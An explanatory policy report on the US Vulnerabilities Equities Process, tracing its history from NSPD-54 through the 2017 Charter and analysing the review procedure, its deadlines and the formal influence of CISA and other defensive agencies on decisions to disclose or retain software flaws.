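# The Vulnerabilities Equities Process and the influence of defensive agencies

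## Why would a government keep a software flaw secret, and how did the US process begin?

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) is the procedure US government agencies use to decide what to do with a software flaw that they know about and the product's maker does not. They can disclose the flaw to the maker so that it can be fixed, or retain it, which means keeping it secret for spying, military operations or police work. The process dates from 2010. The public learned its name in 2014, and on 15 November 2017 the White House published the Charter, an unclassified policy document that sets out how the process works. The agencies' decisions about particular flaws are mostly classified.

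### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a mistake in software or hardware that lets an outsider make a machine do something its owner never allowed, such as reveal passwords. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the mistake. A patch is the maker's correction, usually delivered as an update. A zero-day is an exploitable flaw that neither the maker nor the public knows about. The Washington Times (2017) explained that the name comes from the maker having had zero days to patch the flaw.

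The same software flaw can be useful to both attackers and defenders because both sides run the same products. A ministry in a hostile state and a hospital in Ohio may use the same version of Windows, with the same flaw. An intelligence agency that knows about the flaw can use it to read the ministry's files. It can also tell Microsoft, but the resulting update would protect the ministry as well as the hospital once they installed it, so the agency is tempted to tell nobody. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, points out that an exploit's effectiveness depends on its secrecy, which gives governments a strong incentive to keep quiet about the ones they have developed or bought.

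Stuxnet is a well-known case of a computer worm that used several zero-days to spread. The United States and Israel reportedly built it to sabotage centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program. One of the zero-days was a basic Windows flaw that affected millions of machines around the world, according to Wired's *U.S. Gov Insists It Doesn't Stockpile Zero-Day Exploits to Hack Enemies* (2014). Keeping that flaw secret for use against Iran also left those other machines vulnerable.

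Spies did not always face this choice. During the Cold War the Soviet Union used its own communications technology, and breaking it put no American company at risk. The internet put nearly everyone on similar or identical equipment, a change that Healey (2016), in *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, treats as the origin of the whole problem. (Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, wrote the fullest public history of the process, partly from interviews with participants.)

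In *Heartbleed*, a post he wrote as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, Michael Daniel (2014) said that disclosing a flaw can mean losing intelligence that might stop a terrorist attack or the theft of intellectual property, or that might reveal worse flaws hackers already have. He weighed this against the country's dependence on the internet, both for its economy and for projecting power abroad.

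The risk of keeping a flaw secret depends largely on rediscovery, the chance that someone else independently finds it. Secrecy does ordinary users little harm if nobody else finds the flaw, but if a criminal group finds it next month, the government has left its own citizens open to an attack it could have prevented. The NSA uses the term NOBUS, for "nobody but us", for flaws it considers safe to keep, and Healey reports that the agency was more likely to retain a flaw it put in this class. Outsiders can hardly check this judgment, and the agency itself may struggle to, because a rival who has found the same flaw will also keep it secret.

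### The agencies and their missions

The process takes its name from "equity", the term officials use for an agency's stake in a flaw. The National Security Agency (NSA) has equities both in keeping flaws secret and in disclosing them. It collects signals intelligence, which includes breaking into foreign computers, and it also protects national security systems, the government systems used for intelligence, military command and weapons. John Pescatore, who had worked in security for the NSA, told Bloomberg in 2014 that when one agency has both jobs, "the offensive mission wins".

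Several other agencies want flaws mainly so they can exploit them. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) uses them for espionage and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) for investigations. Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in computer networks, has close ties to the NSA. Admiral Michael Rogers took charge of both in 2014.

Healey places the Departments of Commerce, Treasury, Energy and Homeland Security on the defensive side, but notes that Homeland Security has its own law enforcement agencies and so can have mixed interests. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency within Homeland Security, helps federal civilian agencies and the operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, defend their systems. It does not conduct espionage, so its interest is in getting flaws fixed. Congress created CISA only in 2018,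 so Homeland Security filled CISA's role in the years covered here, when any agency did.

### A policy on paper, 2008 to 2013

In the early 2000s, the NSA decided internally how to handle the software flaws it knew about, weighing the intelligence it would gain against the intelligence it would lose. The agency's director made the decision, and no other department had a formal say.

The US process grew out of a defensive initiative that assumed offensive capabilities were valuable. It began with *National Security Presidential Directive/NSPD-54* (White House, 2008), which President Bush issued on 8 January 2008. The directive was Top Secret, and the NSA released it only in June 2014, after a five-year effort by a privacy group (Aftergood, 2014, *NSA Releases NSPD-54 on Cybersecurity Policy*). It led to a joint plan for using the government's offensive capabilities to defend American systems,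 and the plan called for a Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Slides from January 2009, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2015) later released, describe the same idea of strengthening defenses with "insight from our own offensive capabilities".

The policy followed in February 2010. Its released text, the U.S. government's *Commercial and Government Information Technology and Industrial Control Product or System Vulnerabilities* (2015), acknowledges that several agencies had their own procedures but that there was no government-wide one. Agencies were now to submit any flaw they found that was "newly discovered and not publicly known", but they did not have to submit flaws found before the policy took effect. Experts from the interested agencies would make a recommendation, and the interagency Equities Review Board would ratify it or, if there was no consensus,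 decide by majority vote. The NSA's defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, would serve as Executive Secretariat, circulating the submissions and keeping the records. It was instructed to remain "neutral and independent" of the NSA's own equities. According to Healey, the NSA was also to chair the board.

Healey writes that Homeland Security and the other defensive agencies now "had a seat at the table", but the policy's wording is weaker. It lists Homeland Security among the departments that "may" take part when they have identified an equity of their own. Once the board has decided to release a flaw, the department must coordinate the distribution of the details to states, companies and foreign partners. The government blacked out the passage just before the list of departments that may take part. That passage presumably names the core participants, so the department's exact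 standing in 2010 has to be partly inferred.

In practice it hardly mattered, because the agencies did not follow the policy. Daniel told Zero Day (*U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*) that only the NSA was reviewing flaws between 2010 and 2013. He said the NSA followed the policy internally but did not bring cases to the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy, and that the council had no robust process for involving the other agencies.

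This account is blunter than the one he gave in office. In 2014 he told Wired that the policy "had not been implemented to the full degree that it should have been", and that agencies had probably been disclosing flaws by default without consistently telling each other. The two accounts are compatible, but the later one gives much more detail about who took part. The later account is also supported by a former National Security Council staff member, who told Healey that the process "was dormant" after 2010 and that the NSA did not formally include outside agencies. Documents support it too, though weakly. When the intelligence director's office finished releasing its records on the process in 2015, EFF (2015), the digital rights group that had sued for them, found none newer than 2010.

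If Daniel is right, the civilian defenders had no formal influence over which flaws the government kept secret in those years. Anyone arguing for defense would have been inside the NSA. Michael Hayden, a former director of the agency, told Healey that it never took these decisions lightly, but acknowledged that it might earlier have "trended toward offense".

### Heartbleed and the denial that named the process

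The documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked in 2013 created pressure for change. President Obama appointed a review group, which reported that December. It concluded that, for widely used code, fixing a flaw serves the national interest better than exploiting it "in almost all instances". It also recommended that the National Security Council's staff manage the decisions. Obama accepted the advice in January 2014, according to Healey, but his public list of NSA reforms that month did not mention zero-days. The first hint, which few people noticed, came on 11 March, when Rogers told senators at his confirmation hearing that the NSA and the White House were setting up an interagency process with disclosure as the default.

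On 7 April 2014 researchers announced Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, a free software library that websites use to encrypt their traffic. Attackers could use the flaw to steal passwords and other data that the encryption was meant to protect, and as many as two-thirds of the world's websites were vulnerable. Canada suspended electronic tax filing. Four days after the announcement, Riley (2014) reported in the Bloomberg article *NSA Said to Have Used Heartbleed Bug, Exposing Consumers* that the NSA had known of the flaw for at least two years and had regularly used it to gather intelligence. He cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter.

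The NSA and the Director of National Intelligence both denied it that evening. *NSA Knew About and Exploited Heartbleed---Unless it Didn't* (Wittes, 2014) quoted the director's statement in full. The director's office said that no part of the federal government had known of the flaw before April 2014, and that if anyone had known, the government would have told the people responsible for OpenSSL. To make that believable, the office had to explain how the government handled such cases. It described a "reinvigorated" interagency process, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, and said it was "biased toward responsibly disclosing" flaws unless there was "a clear national security or law enforcement need".

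No public document settles who was right, but the denial looks stronger. It was categorical, it covered the whole government, and Daniel repeated it under his own name two weeks later. Wired called the original report false when it interviewed him that November. Bloomberg's account also requires the NSA to have found the flaw almost as soon as it entered OpenSSL in early 2012, though one of the two sources said that this did happen.

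The strength of the announced bias was unclear. Peter Swire, a law professor who had sat on the review group, told Wired that a presumption of disclosure might mean disclosing 55 percent of the time or 99 percent, and that the group had wanted significantly fewer exceptions than it found. Daniel's post of 28 April listed nine questions he wanted answered whenever an agency proposed to withhold a flaw. Some concern the danger, including how widely the product is used, how much harm an adversary could do, how likely someone else is to discover the flaw, and whether the government would know if someone else were exploiting it. Others concern the benefit, including how badly the government needs the intelligence and whether it could get it another way. One asks whether the government could use the flaw briefly and then disclose it. Daniel attached no weights to the questions and wrote that there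 were "no hard and fast rules", so two officials could agree on all nine answers and still disagree about whether to disclose the flaw.

The larger change was that Daniel, at the National Security Council, now chaired the board himself, while the NSA continued to run its secretariat. In Healey's view, the agency was now "out of the business of deciding for itself".

### How the rules became public

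The government had told the public about the policy but had not released its text. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) requested the document on 6 May 2014 and sued on 1 July. The government at first said the whole document was classified, then gave EFF a heavily redacted copy in September 2015. It had blacked out every reference to "offensive" use, claiming that merely admitting to such use could seriously damage national security. In January 2016 it dropped that claim and released a fuller version. EFF reported that in this version the government conceded that flaws may present competing equities for its "offensive and defensive mission" and that law enforcement might also want to use them.

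The government still would not name all the participating agencies. In March 2016, after nearly two years of litigation, a judge read the complete document in private and upheld the remaining redactions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2016) called the question of naming some small government components "close", but ruled for the government on that too.

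The list came with the Charter, the new rules that Rob Joyce, President Trump's cybersecurity coordinator, published on 15 November 2017. By then, a leak of NSA hacking tools and the WannaCry attack that followed had angered the public about the flaws the government kept secret. In an accompanying statement, reprinted in *Document* by Sauter (2017), Joyce wrote that withholding every flaw was irresponsible, but that disclosing every flaw was "tantamount to unilateral disarmament", since adversaries would go on hunting for their own. He added that the government's disclosures are unlikely to fix the flaws its adversaries use, because it cannot see what they have found. This second argument is weaker than it sounds, because not knowing which flaws an adversary holds is no evidence that few of them match the government's.

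Joyce also promised that "the interests of all stakeholders must be fairly represented", and pointed out that agencies with protective missions take part in the discussions. By 2017, a public, written policy gave civilian defensive agencies a place in the process. But the 2010 policy had also provided for them, and for years the NSA decided without them. A seat on the board is therefore weak evidence of how often a defensive agency changes the result, particularly when the other members include the agencies that found the flaw and want to use it.

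## How does a flaw move from discovery to a decision?

A defensive agency that wants a flaw fixed has to make its case at particular points in the procedure set by the U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), known as the Charter. The agency that found the flaw submits it with a recommendation, the other agencies declare whether they have a stake and whether they agree, and the Equities Review Board decides, subject to appeal. Many steps have deadlines in business days, but the steps most likely to run long have none.

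### Getting a flaw into the process

As under the 2010 policy, a flaw qualifies for review only if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. The Charter keeps the old cut-off, so agencies must submit zero-days found after 16 February 2010 and may submit older ones. A flaw counts as publicly known if its maker is aware of it or if information about it is public, for instance in a trade journal. The government can therefore keep exploiting a flaw without review if the maker knows about it but has not fixed it.

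The rules apply to civilian staff, soldiers and contractors. They cover flaws in commercial products, open-source software and industrial control systems, although some categories are exempt.

The agency that found the flaw decides whether it passes the test. If it does, the agency must notify the Executive Secretariat at the NSA "as soon as is practicable". The agency describes the flaw, identifies the vulnerable products and recommends either disclosure or retention. Because this step has no fixed deadline, an agency could study a flaw for months before any other agency heard of it, and nobody could easily show that it had broken the rule.

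Under a special rule, whoever finds a flaw in equipment or encryption that the NSA has certified for government use reports it to the NSA, which takes responsibility for the flaw and submits it. The NSA presumably also writes the recommendation, even when another agency found the flaw.

### Notice, claims and talks

The secretariat has one business day after acknowledging the submission to notify each participating agency's contact person. Within five business days, an agency with a stake must claim an equity and say whether it agrees with the recommendation. An agency that misses this deadline may be unable to appeal, because the Charter's flowchart reserves appeals for agencies that claimed an equity.

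These limits favor the agency that found the flaw. It may have had months to learn what the flaw can do, while a defensive agency has a week to work out who uses the product and how badly an attack would hurt them.

Departments outside the board can join a case when they have a stake in it, but the Charter does not explain how they would learn that the case exists. Lindsey Polley identified this gap in *To Disclose, or Not to Disclose, That Is the Question* (2022), a doctoral dissertation that draws on interviews with 19 experts. The Department of Health and Human Services, for example, has no permanent seat, so it might not hear about a flaw in hospital equipment unless a board member told it.

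If an agency disagrees with the recommendation, specialists from the submitting agency have seven business days to try to reach consensus with it in talks that include the secretariat. If the talks fail, the participants draw up options for the board.

### The board's decision and appeals

The board has representatives from ten departments and agencies. It meets monthly and can meet sooner for urgent matters. When all the agencies that claimed an equity agree, the board ratifies their recommendation. The Charter provides for a shorter timeline in these cases but does not specify its length. When the agencies disagree, the board seeks its own consensus and, if it finds none, votes on what the Charter calls a preliminary determination. The members should decide "quickly", but Polley notes that the Charter does not define the word.

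The board may rarely vote. A former member told Polley that the method in their time was "not to take a vote, but to get to a consensus", though this is one person's memory of an unstated period. If consensus was the norm, even a complete list of votes would reveal little about which agencies prevailed, since those that gave way would have done so before any vote.

After a vote, an agency with an equity has five business days to contest the result and give its reasons. Any dispute then goes to the National Security Council's committees. Polley explains that, under the presidential memorandum in force when the Charter came out, the national security adviser and the council's staff chose the committee. It could be the Deputies Committee, where the second-ranking officials of the main departments meet, or the Principals Committee, where cabinet members meet. Each new administration may rewrite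 these arrangements.

An appeal can also change which agencies help make the decision. The Commerce Department sits on the Equities Review Board, but the 2017 memorandum gave it no regular seat on either committee. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, had a regular seat on both.

The Charter sets no time limit for resolving an appeal. If the board has voted to disclose, the government must delay disclosure until the appeal is resolved, but the unclassified text contains no rule stopping an agency from using the flaw in the meantime. Delay therefore favors retention, whichever side appealed.

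The White House can reopen a case that no agency has contested. If a "policy concern" arises in the Executive Office of the President about a preliminary determination, the National Security Council official who directs the process arranges another discussion with the board. The Charter does not define "policy concern."

### After the decision

If the decision is to disclose, the submitting agency should tell the maker, or ask another agency to do it, within seven business days "when possible". Polley recommends replacing that phrase with a firm maximum. The agency then follows up so that the board can judge whether the maker is doing enough. If the maker ignores the flaw or moves too slowly, the government may take "other mitigation steps", which the Charter does not describe. The government generally cannot force a company to write a patch.

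Polley's interviewees who had taken part in the deliberations said the board considered the vendor's likely reaction before deciding. They saw little point in disclosing a flaw in a discontinued product that the vendor would never patch, or a flaw whose repair would disable a profitable feature. A few of her interviewees objected, and one called it "very dangerous" to make disclosure depend on the vendor's response. The objection is persuasive for products still in use, because owners who learn that no patch is coming can unplug the device or replace it.

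If the government retains the flaw, the board reassesses it every year until the government discloses it, it becomes public some other way, or someone removes the danger by other means. Critics find a year too long. An essay in War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, lists shorter retention and more frequent reassessment among the changes people have called for.

A faster track applies when an agency discovers that someone is actively exploiting a flaw the government has retained. The agency must report this to the secretariat immediately, and discussions must begin by the next business day. The Charter sets that deadline only for starting the discussion, although Zero Day describes it as one business day to decide whether to disclose. The participants are then to reach consensus "expeditiously" on disclosure or some other response, or take the issue to the board. If nobody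 notices the attack, the flaw is not reconsidered until its annual review.

The government's published figures for 2023 give the number of disclosures but no durations, so outsiders cannot check whether agencies meet any of these deadlines. People outside the executive branch could also do little about a missed one. Polley calls this lack of enforceability the largest loophole she found, since no statute or executive order compels agencies to follow the procedure. The pace suits a modest caseload, but *After the Flood* (Daniel and Healey, 2026) argues that AI will soon uncover so many flaws that the process has to change.

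### The default and the options in between

Under the Charter, agencies are to disclose the flaws they discover by default, because its stated priority is the public's interest in cybersecurity. The exception is when there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using a flaw for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security purposes. The Charter also describes disclosure as clearly in the national interest "in the vast majority of cases".

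On paper, this puts the burden of persuasion on whoever wants to keep the flaw. But the Charter does not define an overriding interest or specify how strong the evidence for one must be. Polley argues that without a minimum standard, nobody can tell whether the board applies the test consistently. The procedure does not enforce the default of disclosure either. The flaw stays secret until someone decides to disclose it, even if a vote is deadlocked, a deadline is missed or an appeal is unresolved.

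A president could also reverse the default of disclosing flaws without a vote in Congress. Healey told Zero Day in early 2025 that he could "easily imagine" the Trump administration keeping flaws secret unless there was a reason to disclose them, but he cited no change in the policy.

The board has other options besides telling the maker everything or telling nobody. The Charter lists four:

- The government can give certain organizations advice that protects them without revealing the flaw. It might tell power companies to switch off a product's remote-access feature, for example, and not explain why.
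- It can limit its own use of the flaw, perhaps to a single operation or a few months.
- It can inform US and allied government bodies at a classified level.
- It can use "indirect means" to inform the maker. The Charter does not explain the phrase, but it could cover a tip through an intermediary that hides the government's role.

These middle options all have drawbacks. Advice to switch off a feature gives a skilled attacker a hint about where to look. Warning allied governments protects their networks but leaves the public exposed. Still, the options give a defensive agency something to bargain for when it is losing the argument over disclosure. Whatever the board decides, the submitting agency must discuss with the other members how to reduce the danger, and those discussions may include people outside the government.

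### What the agencies weigh

The Joyce statement that Sauter reprinted lists four groups of equities: defensive; intelligence, law enforcement and operational; commercial; and international partnership. Annex B of the Charter gives the agencies questions to answer about each group, several of which Daniel had already asked in 2014.

The defensive questions are the most detailed. Polley describes four sets of them:

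- **Threat:** how widely people use the product, and whether attackers who knew of the flaw would be likely to exploit it.
- **Vulnerability:** what access an attacker would need, whether the flaw could do harm without help from other flaws, and how likely attackers are to learn of it.
- **Impact:** how much users rely on the product, and what damage an attack could do.
- **Mitigation:** whether a change of settings would block the attack, whether the maker would produce an effective patch, how many systems would still lack it a year later, and whether the government could detect an attack.

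Disclosing a flaw can also help attackers, who can compare the patched version of a program with the old one, work out what the maker corrected, and then attack everyone who has not yet updated. One of the impact questions the agencies have to consider is therefore whether enough people would install the patch to outweigh the help it gives attackers.

On the operational side, the agencies ask how useful the flaw is now, and might become, for intelligence, military operations or gathering criminal evidence. They consider whether it would work against hostile hackers or high-priority targets, and whether it could protect troops or civilians. They also ask whether another method would bring the same benefit, and whether disclosure would expose an intelligence source or technique.

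The other two groups cover much less. The commercial group concerns how the government's relations with industry would suffer if its knowledge of the flaw came out, and the international group concerns the same risk with allies. Polley concludes that Annex B almost entirely omits the interests of industry and the public. That slightly overstates the omission, because the defensive questions cover the harm an attack could cause and whether businesses and consumers would install a patch. But she is right that the commercial questions are about embarrassment to the government, and a company's losses from an attack have to be considered under another heading.

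Engineers can measure some of the factors in the decision. They can test in a laboratory what access an attack requires and whether changing a setting stops it. They can scan the internet for exposed devices, and they can roughly estimate how many owners will install an update from how many installed earlier ones. An intelligence agency can count the reports a flaw has already produced. Other questions call for judgement, because nobody can measure whether a Russian or Chinese team will find the same flaw, what a target will reveal in future, or how angry an ally would be to learn that the flaw had been kept secret.

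Statistical tools are of limited help. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, but it scores only publicly catalogued flaws, so it does not cover zero-days. The security company Rapid7 also warns that EPSS was trained on attackers' past behavior, which may not reflect what attackers with AI can now do.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and was a senior security strategist at Microsoft, doubts that the agencies can do even the measurable part well. She told Zero Day that no reliable formula exists and that Microsoft itself struggles to gauge the risk of many flaws, and she asked how the federal government could do it if vendors can't. A software company may know how many direct customers run a piece of code, but it has much more trouble finding out how many other firms have built that code into medical devices, banking machines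 or critical infrastructure equipment.

Her objection applies even to the question of how widely people use a product, which looks like one of the easiest on the list. The benefits of keeping a flaw are uncertain too, so her objection does not show that the board should disclose everything. But uncertainty probably weakens the defensive agency's case more. An intelligence agency can point to a particular target and the files it has already obtained, while a defensive agency has to argue from attacks that may never happen on devices it cannot count. If the default worked as written, the agency that wants to keep the flaw would have to justify secrecy, and doubt about the harm would not be enough.

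Like Daniel's list, the Charter does not weight the answers or give a formula for combining them. Under the Charter, agencies should use repeatable methods "to the extent possible and practical" that take into account factors such as prevalence, reliance and severity. Joyce described the result as "repeatable and defensible" but conceded in the same statement that there are "rarely black and white answers".

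One of Polley's interviewees thought the real problem might be that the policy didn't rank the agencies' priorities, so they had to renegotiate them for every flaw. If the policy clearly put defense first, this person argued, the offensive side would have to justify keeping a flaw secret. The Charter's default already appears to do this. This is only one opinion, but it suggests that the default has not settled the question even for people who know the process well.

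### One router flaw, counted in business days

Suppose the NSA finds a flaw in a router that millions of homes and small businesses use. The flaw lets anyone on the internet take over the device without a password. Day 0 is the day the secretariat acknowledges the NSA's submission. Assume that each time limit runs from the end of the previous step, that everyone takes the full time allowed, and that the board's next monthly meeting falls on day 15.

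In the consensus case, the NSA recommends disclosure and every agency with an equity agrees. In the contested case, the NSA recommends retention because officials of a hostile government use the router at home, and Homeland Security objects. The board votes to disclose, the NSA contests the vote, and the Deputies Committee upholds it 20 business days later. The 20-day interval is a guess, since the Charter gives no figure for it.

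| Step | Time limit | Consensus | Contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA submits the flaw | None | Before day 0 | Before day 0 |
| Secretariat acknowledges it | None | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Secretariat notifies the agencies | 1 day | Day 1 | Day 1 |
| Agencies claim equities and take positions | 5 days | Day 6 | Day 6 |
| Disagreeing agencies hold talks | 7 days | Not needed | Day 13 |
| Board decides | None (meets monthly) | Day 15 | Day 15 |
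| NSA contests the vote | 5 days | Not needed | Day 20 |
| Deputies Committee settles the dispute | None | Not needed | Day 40 |
| NSA tells the maker | 7 days, when possible | Day 22 | Day 47 |

If the agencies reach consensus, the maker learns about the flaw after 22 business days, or roughly a month. Nine of those days are spent waiting for the board to meet. If the board met the day after the agencies agreed, the maker would know by day 14.

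The contested case takes more than nine weeks, and the steps with fixed limits account for 25 of its 47 working days. The rest depends on the board's calendar and, above all, on the deputies' committee, which could take a year without breaching the Charter. During that year the router's maker would not know about the flaw, even though the board had already voted to disclose it.

Suppose the board had instead voted to retain the flaw, and Homeland Security had appealed and lost on day 40. The next required review would come a year later, or about 250 business days. If the FBI noticed criminals breaking into the routers three months into that year, it would have to report the attacks immediately, and the agencies would have to start discussing the flaw by the next business day. Even if they agreed to disclose it that day, the NSA might take another seven business days to tell the maker. The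 maker would still have to write a patch, and the routers' owners would have to install it, while the break-ins continued.

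## How much formal weight does CISA have on the review board?

An agency influences a decision if the decision would have been different without it. If the NSA recommends disclosing a flaw and CISA agrees, CISA has taken part in the decision without changing it. People outside the government can't observe what would have happened without a given agency, so they have to rely on indirect signs, such as whether the agency has a vote, whether it controls the information and the agenda, whether it can delay a decision it dislikes, and how often it prevails when other agencies disagree. The published rules contain a fair amount about votes, agendas and delays, but almost nothing about who wins the disagreements.

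### CISA's place among the ten members

The Charter does not mention CISA, which Congress created a year after the Charter came out. The Charter lists ten members, some with named offices inside them. It does not sort them into sides, so the right-hand column below is inferred from what each body does.

| Member | Offices the Charter names | Likely interest in a dispute (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
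| Office of Management and Budget | None | Unclear, though it oversees the security of civilian agencies' networks |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Intelligence Community Security Coordination Center | Mostly retention |
| Treasury | None | Disclosure, to protect banks |
| State | None | Unclear, since it both uses intelligence and deals with allies |
| Justice | FBI, National Cyber Investigative Joint Task Force | Mostly retention, for investigations |
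| Homeland Security | National Cybersecurity and Communications Integration Center, Secret Service | Mostly disclosure |
| Energy | None | Disclosure, to protect the power grid |
| Defense | NSA (its defensive and intelligence sides), Cyber Command, Cyber Crime Center | Mostly retention |
| Commerce | None | Disclosure, to protect industry |
| CIA | None | Retention |

CISA is represented on the review board through the Department of Homeland Security's seat. Under that seat, the Charter lists an integration center that collected reports of attacks and shared warnings with agencies and companies. CISA took over the center's work in 2018. Under the Charter, a change in an agency's name does not affect its participation, so CISA has presumably inherited the center's place.

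The Department of Homeland Security has had a permanent place on the review board since 2017. The U.S. government's 2010 policy had listed it only among the "other participants" who might join a case, although it had helped design the process. Schwartz and Knake (2016), who had both worked on cybersecurity policy at the National Security Council, report in *Government's Role in Vulnerability Disclosure* that the department belonged to the working group that did so in 2008 and 2009.

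CISA shares the Department of Homeland Security's seat on the board with the Secret Service, which guards presidents but also investigates financial and computer crime. Secret Service agents may want to use a flaw to get into a suspect's phone or server. The Charter authorizes each representative to speak for the head of the agency, in this case the Secretary of Homeland Security, so CISA has to persuade its own department before it can persuade the rest of the board. If the Secret Service wants to keep a flaw that CISA wants fixed, the Charter has no rule for settling the disagreement and doesn't require the department to tell the board about it. CISA could therefore lose the argument without the board's records showing that it had disagreed.

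Formally, the NSA is in much the same position as CISA. It has no seat of its own and shares the Defense Department's with Cyber Command and a center that investigates computer crime. The NSA's two halves, which the Charter lists separately, may disagree with each other. But Cyber Command wants flaws for its operations, so the NSA's intelligence side has an ally within its department, whereas CISA has no such ally in the Secret Service.

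### Counting the votes

The 2010 policy set a majority rule and gave each department or agency one member, with two alternates. The Charter did not repeat the majority rule. Members who cannot agree now "vote on a preliminary determination", but the Charter does not specify a threshold, a tie-break or how many votes each department has.

The natural guess is that each member has one vote and a simple majority decides. If the offices named in the table voted separately, Defense would gain more votes than Homeland Security, but nothing public suggests that they do. The Charter mentions a chair but does not specify who holds the position or whether the chair votes. Under President Obama, Michael Daniel chaired the board from the National Security Council, which is not one of the ten members.

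Suppose each member has one vote and the chair has none. Homeland Security, Treasury, Energy and Commerce, the four departments that Healey places on the defensive side, vote to disclose a flaw, while Defense, the CIA, the intelligence director's office and Justice vote to keep it secret. Disclosure needs six of the ten votes, so Homeland Security has to win over both remaining members, the Office of Management and Budget and the State Department. The other side needs only one of them, because a 5–5 tie leaves the flaw secret. If the board requires a two-thirds majority, disclosure takes seven votes, so one of the four opposed members would also have to switch.

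This line-up is a guess, and agencies would often depart from it in real cases. The State Department might want a flaw fixed because an ally's ministries depend on the product, or kept secret because U.S. diplomats read the intelligence gained by exploiting it. The Justice Department might favor disclosure if criminals could easily find the flaw and use it against thousands of victims.

Polley found a less favorable balance for defenders. One theme of her interviews was that the intelligence community has a majority on the board and that this may be influencing the outcomes. It does have a majority if one counts every department that contains an intelligence office, which includes eight of the ten members, all but Commerce and the Office of Management and Budget. But that count groups Treasury's analysts, who study subjects such as terrorist financing, with the NSA's hackers. A better way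 to sort the members is by whether their own operations would end if the maker patched the flaw. Treasury's and Energy's usually would not, although both departments might lose intelligence reports from other agencies' operations.

Polley's interviews also indicated that an agency's affiliation influences whether it favors disclosure or retention. This makes the board's composition more important, because if representatives mostly defend their employers' missions rather than judge each flaw on its merits, the list of members does much to determine the result.

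A seat on the board gives an agency some influence even when it is outvoted. In Healey's description, an agency that wants to keep a flaw secret has to argue its case in front of the agencies most concerned with critical infrastructure. Those agencies learn that the flaw exists and can press for one of the middle options, such as a limit on how long the government uses it, neither of which they could do when the NSA decided alone. By this measure, Homeland Security has as much formal weight as Defense or Commerce, and CISA has as much of that weight as the Secretary allows.

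### Who supplies the information

The board votes at the end of the process, after the other agencies have responded to a description and recommendation from the agency that found the flaw. If none of them objects, the board approves the recommendation, even if it is to keep the flaw secret. The default of disclosure therefore depends on someone reading the submission and recognizing the danger in time.

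The agencies that submit flaws are probably mostly those that look for flaws to use, chiefly the NSA, the CIA and Cyber Command. CISA hears about many flaws from outside researchers and from organizations recovering from attacks, and the Charter exempts such flaws from review when an agency intends to disclose them quickly. The exemption is good for security, but it means CISA seldom writes the first recommendation. This is an inference, since the government has not published submissions by agency. An agency that finds a flaw it could use does not always recommend secrecy, because it may already have a better way into the same target, or the flaw may be too unreliable.

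The NSA also has control through its role as Executive Secretariat. It circulates submissions, keeps the records, and writes the annual report. It also prepares the agendas for the board's meetings, according to *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* from the National Cryptologic Foundation, a private body that supports the NSA's museum. The Charter does not mention agendas, although the office that handles the paperwork would be the obvious one to prepare them. The board normally meets once a month, so leaving a case off one agenda could delay it by a month.

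The Charter keeps the 2010 requirement that the secretariat be neutral. It also places the NSA, as secretariat, under the "authority, direction and control" of the Secretary of Defense, whose department has a vote in the same cases. The two requirements are hard to reconcile, and the unclassified text provides no way to complain about bias.

In 2010 the design was a little more protective because the secretariat was the NSA's defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate. Schwartz and Knake describe that directorate as historically a strong advocate for security over intelligence collection. They thought Admiral Rogers's 2016 decision to merge it with the signals intelligence directorate cast doubt on whether the NSA could run the process neutrally, and they wanted Homeland Security to take over. The Charter instead gave the job to the NSA as a whole. The agency's defensive staff have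 had a separate branch again since it set up the Cybersecurity Directorate in 2019, but the Charter doesn't assign the secretariat to that branch.

Experts disagree about whether it matters that the NSA holds the secretariat. Polley's interviews supported leaving it there. Schwartz and Knake had doubts, but they worried mainly about the "appearance of conflict". They described no case that the NSA had slanted, and they judged that the process had worked well under Obama. Holding the secretariat gives the NSA opportunities to tilt a case, but there is no public evidence that it has done so.

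The Charter requires less detailed records than the 2010 policy did. In 2010 the secretariat had to record when each flaw was discovered and by whom. The Charter requires only the submitting agency, the decision and its date, and whether the board must review the flaw again. The secretariat may record more, but if it doesn't, a defensive agency that suspects a finder of withholding a flaw for months before submitting it will find no discovery date in the file.

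The annual report changed in a similar way. The 2010 policy called for reports that would help officials assess how often agencies appealed, how consistent the decisions were and how much the participating organizations trusted the process. Under the Charter, the official who directs the process decides which statistics to include. Figures on appeals and trust would be among the best available evidence of whether the defensive agencies think they get a fair hearing.

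### What an appeal is worth to each side

Because a flaw stays secret during an appeal whichever side brings it, the two sides have very different reasons to appeal.

Suppose a flaw yields intelligence worth *v* per day, an appeal lasts *T* days, and the agency that appeals wins with probability *p*. An intelligence agency that appeals against disclosure gains about *v* × *T* whether it wins or loses, plus *p* times the value of keeping the flaw afterward. A defensive agency that appeals against retention gains only *p* times the value of getting the flaw fixed. If *p* is zero, the defensive agency gains nothing by appealing, but the intelligence agency still gets *T* more days of access, which was 20 business days in the router example.

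An agency that repeatedly appealed hopeless cases would annoy the very senior officials on the committees, as well as the other agencies it has to face at the next monthly meeting. Appeals may be rare for that reason. The intelligence agency's ability to delay disclosure by appealing probably matters more as a bargaining threat, and the defensive agency has no comparable threat. Before any vote, the intelligence agency can point out that losing the vote won't get the flaw fixed soon, and offer to disclose it in six months instead.

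There is a good reason to suspend disclosure during an appeal, since a flaw cannot be made secret again once the maker knows about it. The Charter thus protects the intelligence agency from an irreversible loss, but it leaves the public exposed to one during the delay. If criminals find the router flaw while the deputies are deliberating, a later decision to disclose it will not recover what they stole.

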